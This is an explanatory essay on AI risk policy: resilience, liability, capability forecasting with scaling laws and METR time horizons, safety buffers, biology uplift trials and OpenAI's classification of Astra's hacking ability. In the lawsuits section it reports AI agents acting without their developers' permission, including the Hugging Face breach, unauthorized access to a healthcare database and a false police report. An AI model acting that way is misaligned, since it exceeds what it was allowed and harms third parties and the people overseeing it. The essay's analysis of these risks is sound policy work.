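Speed limits, capability thresholds and emergency orders all require someone to measure how dangerous a model is, and preferably to predict how dangerous the next one will be. People who favour resilience think governments can manage without most of that knowledge. The harm a model does depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and how well their targets can defend themselves. A government can strengthen those defences without knowing which model attackers will use, or when.

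The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They expect people to stay in control throughout.

### From capability to harm

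Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If this pattern holds, harm will not jump suddenly when capability does, and medical or aviation regulators will have time to write rules for each use.

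Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that criminals don't have to wait for any of this. For misuse, their argument depends instead on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset this balance for a while, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

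Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts of catastrophe. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has either for AI disasters, so the published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on an estimate that reasonable people can reject.

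They would rather start with policies that help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But part of their programme depends on a forecast. They also favour competition and the open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course.

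Narayanan has kept to this position through 2026. In July, days before the Hugging Face breach became public, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework was correct barring a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He made the same case in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The announcement makes the discontinuity he allowed for look much less remote than it did in 2025, though it doesn't refute his argument that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

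### Adapting, reporting and paying for harm

Most AI safety policy tries to change what models can do or who can get them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue that once a capability exists, society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. In the case of an email scam to steal hospital passwords, police can deter scammers by prosecuting them, the hospital can filter email and require a second proof of identity, and it can restore its records from backups if the attack succeeds. They call the capacity to adapt in this way "resilience." They see adaptation as a complement to controls on capabilities, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject most attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

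Biological defences follow the same logic. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures would all work against terrorists who don't use AI, too.

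Incident reporting lets people learn from failures that nobody predicted. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor want to know much more about everyday use and misuse. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a proposal in Congress that is closer to a circuit breaker, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly, including when they lose control of them.

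Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It has great appeal because officials don't have to foresee each danger. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers itself, and it knows its own models better than any regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that causes can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. It is fairly easy to tell whether a faulty product caused a transport accident, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, and some AI harms will be just as hard to trace.

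### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to prepare between the first demonstration of a capability and when it becomes widely accessible. (A safety buffer, by contrast, is a distance in capability.) In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this period well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading.

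The buffer ends at the latest when an open-weight model has the capability, because anyone can download the model and no company can then enforce restrictions on it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks, and it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that testers set it.

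The research group Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

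These figures depend a good deal on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so estimates based on them may understate the gap.

Defenders can gain time if a developer warns them before release. OpenAI warned about Astra four weeks before releasing it. Adding Epoch AI's cyber gap to those four weeks gives roughly seven to eight months between the warning and an open-weight equivalent, while adding its overall gap gives about five. Both estimates hold only if Astra's abilities spread at the average rate and nobody steals the weights or gets past the restrictions first.

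Five to eight months is enough for a large software company to search its own code with the new model and repair what it finds. It helps if developers give defenders access first, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. But repairs also have to reach users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix can therefore show attackers where the flaw is while users are still exposed to it, and a long buffer before publication does not prevent this.

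Hospitals and water companies can't respond as quickly as browser makers. Many would need money from next year's budget, and some would have to replace equipment that nobody can update. New institutions take even longer, as the unfinished federal rules on reporting cyber incidents show. Work on these defences has to start before the capability appears, so somebody has to judge roughly what is coming. The judgement can be crude, since officials have known for years that AI might help hackers and bioterrorists, and they don't need to know the exact month. Resilience makes forecasting much less important, but governments still need forecasts to decide what to build first.

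In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep the most powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself. This difficulty is also the best practical objection to their plan, because a government that can barely staff one AI testing centre would have to help protect thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities.

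Their enthusiasm for open models is also hard to reconcile with the adaptation buffer, because an open release at the frontier would end the buffer as soon as it began. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but they reject relying on such delays as the main defence, since one cheaper training method could eliminate them.

### Harms that nobody can undo or pay for

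Recovering from a shock and learning from it is a good plan only if the first shock is survivable. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI might not be.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the question. They also expect organizations to try out an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut down and redesign any system that breaks rules to reach its goal.

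The asteroid example is less comforting than intended. Astronomers had seven years to measure its path, and waiting did not increase the danger. But AI companies keep building more capable models while researchers study the risk. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 only partly fits the other prediction. It tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, but within two months it also released its first model at the Critical cyber level.

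Liability has trouble with catastrophes for a more mundane reason, which is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth *W* has a probability *p* of causing damage *D*, then

expected harm = *p* × *D*

expected payment = *p* × min(*D*, *W*)

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $100 million, because bankruptcy caps its losses at what it is worth. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $100 million a year on removing the danger, a twentieth of the expected harm. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof".

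Insurance would normally help, since it adds money and insurers can insist on precautions. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Courts could narrow the gap by imposing heavy penalties for near misses, so that a company paid for dangerous conduct while it still had the money. But to set the penalty, a judge would need to estimate how likely the accident was and how bad it might have been, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of estimate.

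### The lawsuits of November 2026

Lawyers had already been suing over chatbots' conversations with users, and Axios suggested in March that judges might set safety standards before Congress did. Two cases filed in San Francisco in November instead concern AI agents that act without their developers' permission.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's law against unfair competition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents beyond the Hugging Face breach, including an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models and are not seeking compensation, as Swenson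 (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The nonprofits have filed a liability case, but they are mainly asking a state court to order the halt that some campaigners want from governments. Much of their argument rests on the companies' own predictions of catastrophe. A judge who found those predictions too speculative could still act on the incidents, but the incidents would support a much narrower order.

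Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

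California's case is the better test of liability because the damage has already happened and the company admits its agents caused it. The case also involves a model that OpenAI had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so they thought the speed of progress in the laboratory mattered little. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer because it could not prepare for a model it didn't know existed. Its only possible protection was good general security, which supports the case for resilience, but the breach also gives outsiders a reason to care what companies are testing.

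The breach also weakens their objection to restricting companies that make useful tools because of what criminals might do with them. In this case, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and there was no criminal user.

Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, when Astra had already been on sale for ten weeks. A final judgment could take years. A judge can impose temporary restrictions much sooner, but would first have to decide how likely OpenAI's agents are to do further harm.

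## Can future capabilities be predicted from today's models?

A judge deciding whether to restrain OpenAI, an official setting a speed limit and a company choosing a safety buffer all need some idea of what the next models will be able to do. Researchers usually predict this by finding a quantity that has changed steadily for years and assuming it will keep changing at the same rate. But the quantities that are easiest to predict are the least informative about particular abilities.

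### Scaling laws and what they leave out

The steadiest trends concern training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the score OpenAI has suggested for its thresholds.) Researchers train a series of small models, record the loss of each, and fit a curve that they can extend to larger ones. This curve is a scaling law. In the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and *D* words or parts of words in its training data has the loss

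*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and researchers estimate *A*, *B*, α and β from the small models. Returns diminish quickly. If α were 0.3, a developer would need ten times as many parameters to halve the middle term. But because the returns are predictable, the developer can estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it.

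Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, so a company cannot tell from it whether a model will be able to write a working cyberattack. On some tests, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that such jumps depend heavily on how testers score the answers. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump to a forecaster who tracks only finished tasks.

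Smooth growth in a model's underlying skill is useful to forecasters but only partly reassuring for safety. An attack that needs ten steps works only if every step does, so the danger can rise sharply even when the skill grows smoothly. Performance on single tasks is also hard to forecast. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found in 2024 that training compute predicted models' combined score on a large collection of tasks but not their scores on individual ones.

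A scaling law also describes only one family of models, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way around these limits, called observational scaling. They used the scores of published models on many benchmarks (standard tests). Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they found that a single combined score accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. They treated this combined score as a measure of general capability and linked it to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near both ends.

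This method can predict a new model family's other results only after someone has tested the family on several benchmarks. Within a known family, it can also predict results from compute alone, but Pimpale and colleagues note that these predictions would be too low for later families with better algorithms. A dangerous skill might also fall within the 20% of the variation that general capability doesn't explain.

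### Time horizons

METR wanted a scale with some meaning outside a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability *p* that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

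*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so this doesn't mean GPT-5 could work alone for that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

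Time horizons have grown exponentially, and METR's estimates of the doubling time depend mainly on which years it includes. The 2026 figures come from METR's January revision (METR, 2026), which uses longer tasks and fewer flawed ones.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | From 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
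| January 2026, new tasks | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | From 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |

METR's estimate of the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 has barely changed, while new tasks cut the estimate for recent models by about a fifth. The common claim that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four exaggerates the change because the two figures cover different periods. METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

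A forecaster needs a starting level as well as a rate, and the level is much less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than forecast.

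Time horizons have also become harder to measure as models have outgrown METR's tasks. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR later added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

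Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours.

Steady doubling of time horizons may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size in the way that temperature does. This is tolerable for predicting when models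 will manage 40-hour tasks, but it is a bigger problem for establishing whether progress has sped up.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with full instructions and a computer can mark the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed in real research, and 41 times as long as those Google's managed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years at the recent rate. Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

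Judgment seems to explain part of the gap. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The time-horizon trend is therefore a better guide to work whose success a computer can check. Finding and exploiting software flaws is largely that kind of work, so time horizons are more relevant to cyberattacks than to automating research.

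### A forecast for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made predictions for January 2026 after checking which of six methods would have worked best in the past. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from either a model's training compute or its release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general capability, either Ruan and colleagues' combined score or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, and then converted it into a benchmark score. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

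They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models in each group, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
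| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both indirect routes, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo route for their actual forecast because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked scores on some of the benchmarks.

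"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes separate predictions for models with a simple set-up and models with the best tools and prompts available. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it predicts 54% with the simple set-up and 87% with the better one. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the predictions are 55% and 66%. It also predicts a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research where 1 is expert level.

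The best SWE-Bench Verified scores rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% in late 2025, according to *The November Revolution*, a history of that period. If scores changed little over the last weeks of the year, the 87% forecast was about seven points too high. That is a respectable result, close to the error in the backtests, but it is less impressive when measured by failures, because models left about 20% of the bugs unfixed instead of 13%. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, since they had fitted their curves mostly to models that did not yet reason at length before answering. The result does not directly test their hacking forecast, which would matter more to a safety team.

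The gap between their two set-ups may matter more than the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. On their curves, models with good tools would reach 90% in about March 2026, and those with simple tools in January 2028. A company that put too little effort into elicitation could therefore believe it had almost two more years than it did.

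The forecast for the ability closest to self-improvement was too uncertain for any company to schedule its safeguards around. The estimate for when models would match the RE-Bench experts was about December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Whether AI research is breaking the trends

All these forecasts assume that progress will continue at roughly its past rate. That assumption may fail if AI systems now do much of the research, and Amodei thinks it began to fail in the summer of 2026.

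The most detailed evidence comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The public evidence rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

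Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders might have missed the acceleration altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. Anthropic's public statements also lagged behind its private view. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version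 Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess moved some prominent forecasts by about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. He means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A forecast that can move so far after one heavily redacted report is a weak basis for setting deadlines, even if it proves right.

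Faster researchers do not necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic clarified in April that its threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher completes the work only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a very large increase in the amount of code suggests researchers have found ways round the other bottlenecks, because a strict bottleneck elsewhere in the work would limit how much code they could produce. They may also be writing more code of little value.

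Controlled experiments measure speed-ups better than employee surveys do. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was so small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, which had a clear goal.

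OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use AI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days' work for every day worked by a person, whereas until June they had done less than people. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had much more computing power. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures. Among tasks the agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. A November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, double the share in March.

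Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code in October, yet its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organizational investment.

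About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements need not conflict, because the company released several models in between, and because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up if it offsets a slowdown elsewhere. But an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and the remark would be more convincing if the company published new figures showing that the index had turned upward.

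The evidence suggests that progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated at Anthropic, though by how much is very uncertain. It doesn't yet establish that progress has accelerated across the industry. A company planning its safeguards shouldn't wait for that evidence, because it would lose more by wrongly assuming steady progress than by preparing a few months early.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

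Anthropic's first policy turned a forecast of this kind into a rule, the sixfold safety buffer. How much time such a buffer allows depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows *G*-fold in a year, it grows by a factor of *G* raised to the power *t*/12 in *t* months. Setting this equal to the buffer *B* gives

months until the buffer runs out = 12 × ln(*B*) / ln(*G*)

The growth rates below are illustrations, not estimates for any company. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used in large training runs doubled about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, tenfold annual growth would also require algorithms to become about four times as efficient each year. Doubling the pace of progress squares *G*, so a company that normally grows tenfold a year would grow a hundredfold at twice the pace.

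The last two columns show the worst case, in which a model enters the buffer just after a round of tests and nobody notices until the next round.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Time left with tests every 3 months | Time left with tests every 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 3.3 months | 0.3 months |
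| 100-fold | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | None |

Running the tests takes up little of this time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. Reviews and safeguards take much longer. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took 3.7 months. Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 safeguards when it described its plans for them in October 2024, and it activated them seven months later. At tenfold annual growth, a sixfold buffer would have covered those seven months only if Anthropic had noticed the danger within about two months. At thirtyfold annual growth, even noticing it immediately would have been too late.

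A company can rearrange the formula to calculate how large a buffer it needs. To cover three months between tests and seven months of building, the buffer would have to be about 7 if effective compute grew tenfold a year, 17 if it grew thirtyfold and 46 if it grew a hundredfold. With a buffer of 46, the company would have to start building safeguards when its models had about one forty-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. Many of those models would be harmless, and the company would be paying for protections it might not need.

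All of this assumes that the company knows how much effective compute separates its current model from a dangerous one. In 2024, Anthropic could not predict that distance with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and it said that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like.

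A buffer measured in effective compute also does not account for improvements that need no further training, such as the better tools that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

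## What tests of a current model show about future danger

Even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would leave open how much harm the model could do. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and a test score measures neither. To get from a score to a claim about risk, a company has to assume five things:

1. The testers brought out everything the model can do.
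2. The test resembles the real task closely enough.
3. Someone who gained the ability could and would use it to cause harm.
4. The company's safeguards are running wherever people use the model.
5. The result will still hold for the next model.

An unrealistic test can make a model seem more dangerous than it is by leaving out the hardest parts of a task, or less dangerous by leaving out the help that a real attacker would have.

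### Biology tests that stopped being informative

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts.

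Because of results like these, Anthropic lost its best argument for safety, which was that its models failed even the quick biology tests. By February 2026 the models were passing most of those tests. This left Anthropic in what it called the "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either.

Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. It did not name the trial, but its account fits the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together simulate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77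 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
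| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People with AI also got further in the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

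So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a large effect on its main measure. If ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as finished without it, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

The low completion rate could also reflect both the models' mistakes and the participants' inexperience. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more experienced user might have noticed the mistakes or asked better questions. The trial therefore measured what novices could get out of the models, which may be well below what the models could do.

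Succeeding in the laboratory is also still some way from carrying out an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is an informed guess, but nobody has a better way to turn a laboratory result into a probability of disaster.

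The trial's last session was on August 22, 2025, and the results came out six months later. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about later models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whom a trial of novices does not represent.

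The argument for releasing such a model depends heavily on its safeguards, which work only if they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not cover those conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Finding the gap required checking where the filters were running, because testing how well they blocked dangerous requests could not have revealed it.

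### How OpenAI classified Astra

People who test hacking ability have an advantage over those who test biological risk because they can let a model carry out much of the dangerous task on an isolated computer. This helped OpenAI reach a firmer conclusion about Astra than Anthropic had reached about biology.

When OpenAI warned on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had expert assessments and a few days of preliminary test results. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it.

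Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test it could have passed, and Astra might have seen the flaws and their solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded in running its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text in the process. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

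Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It combined several previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

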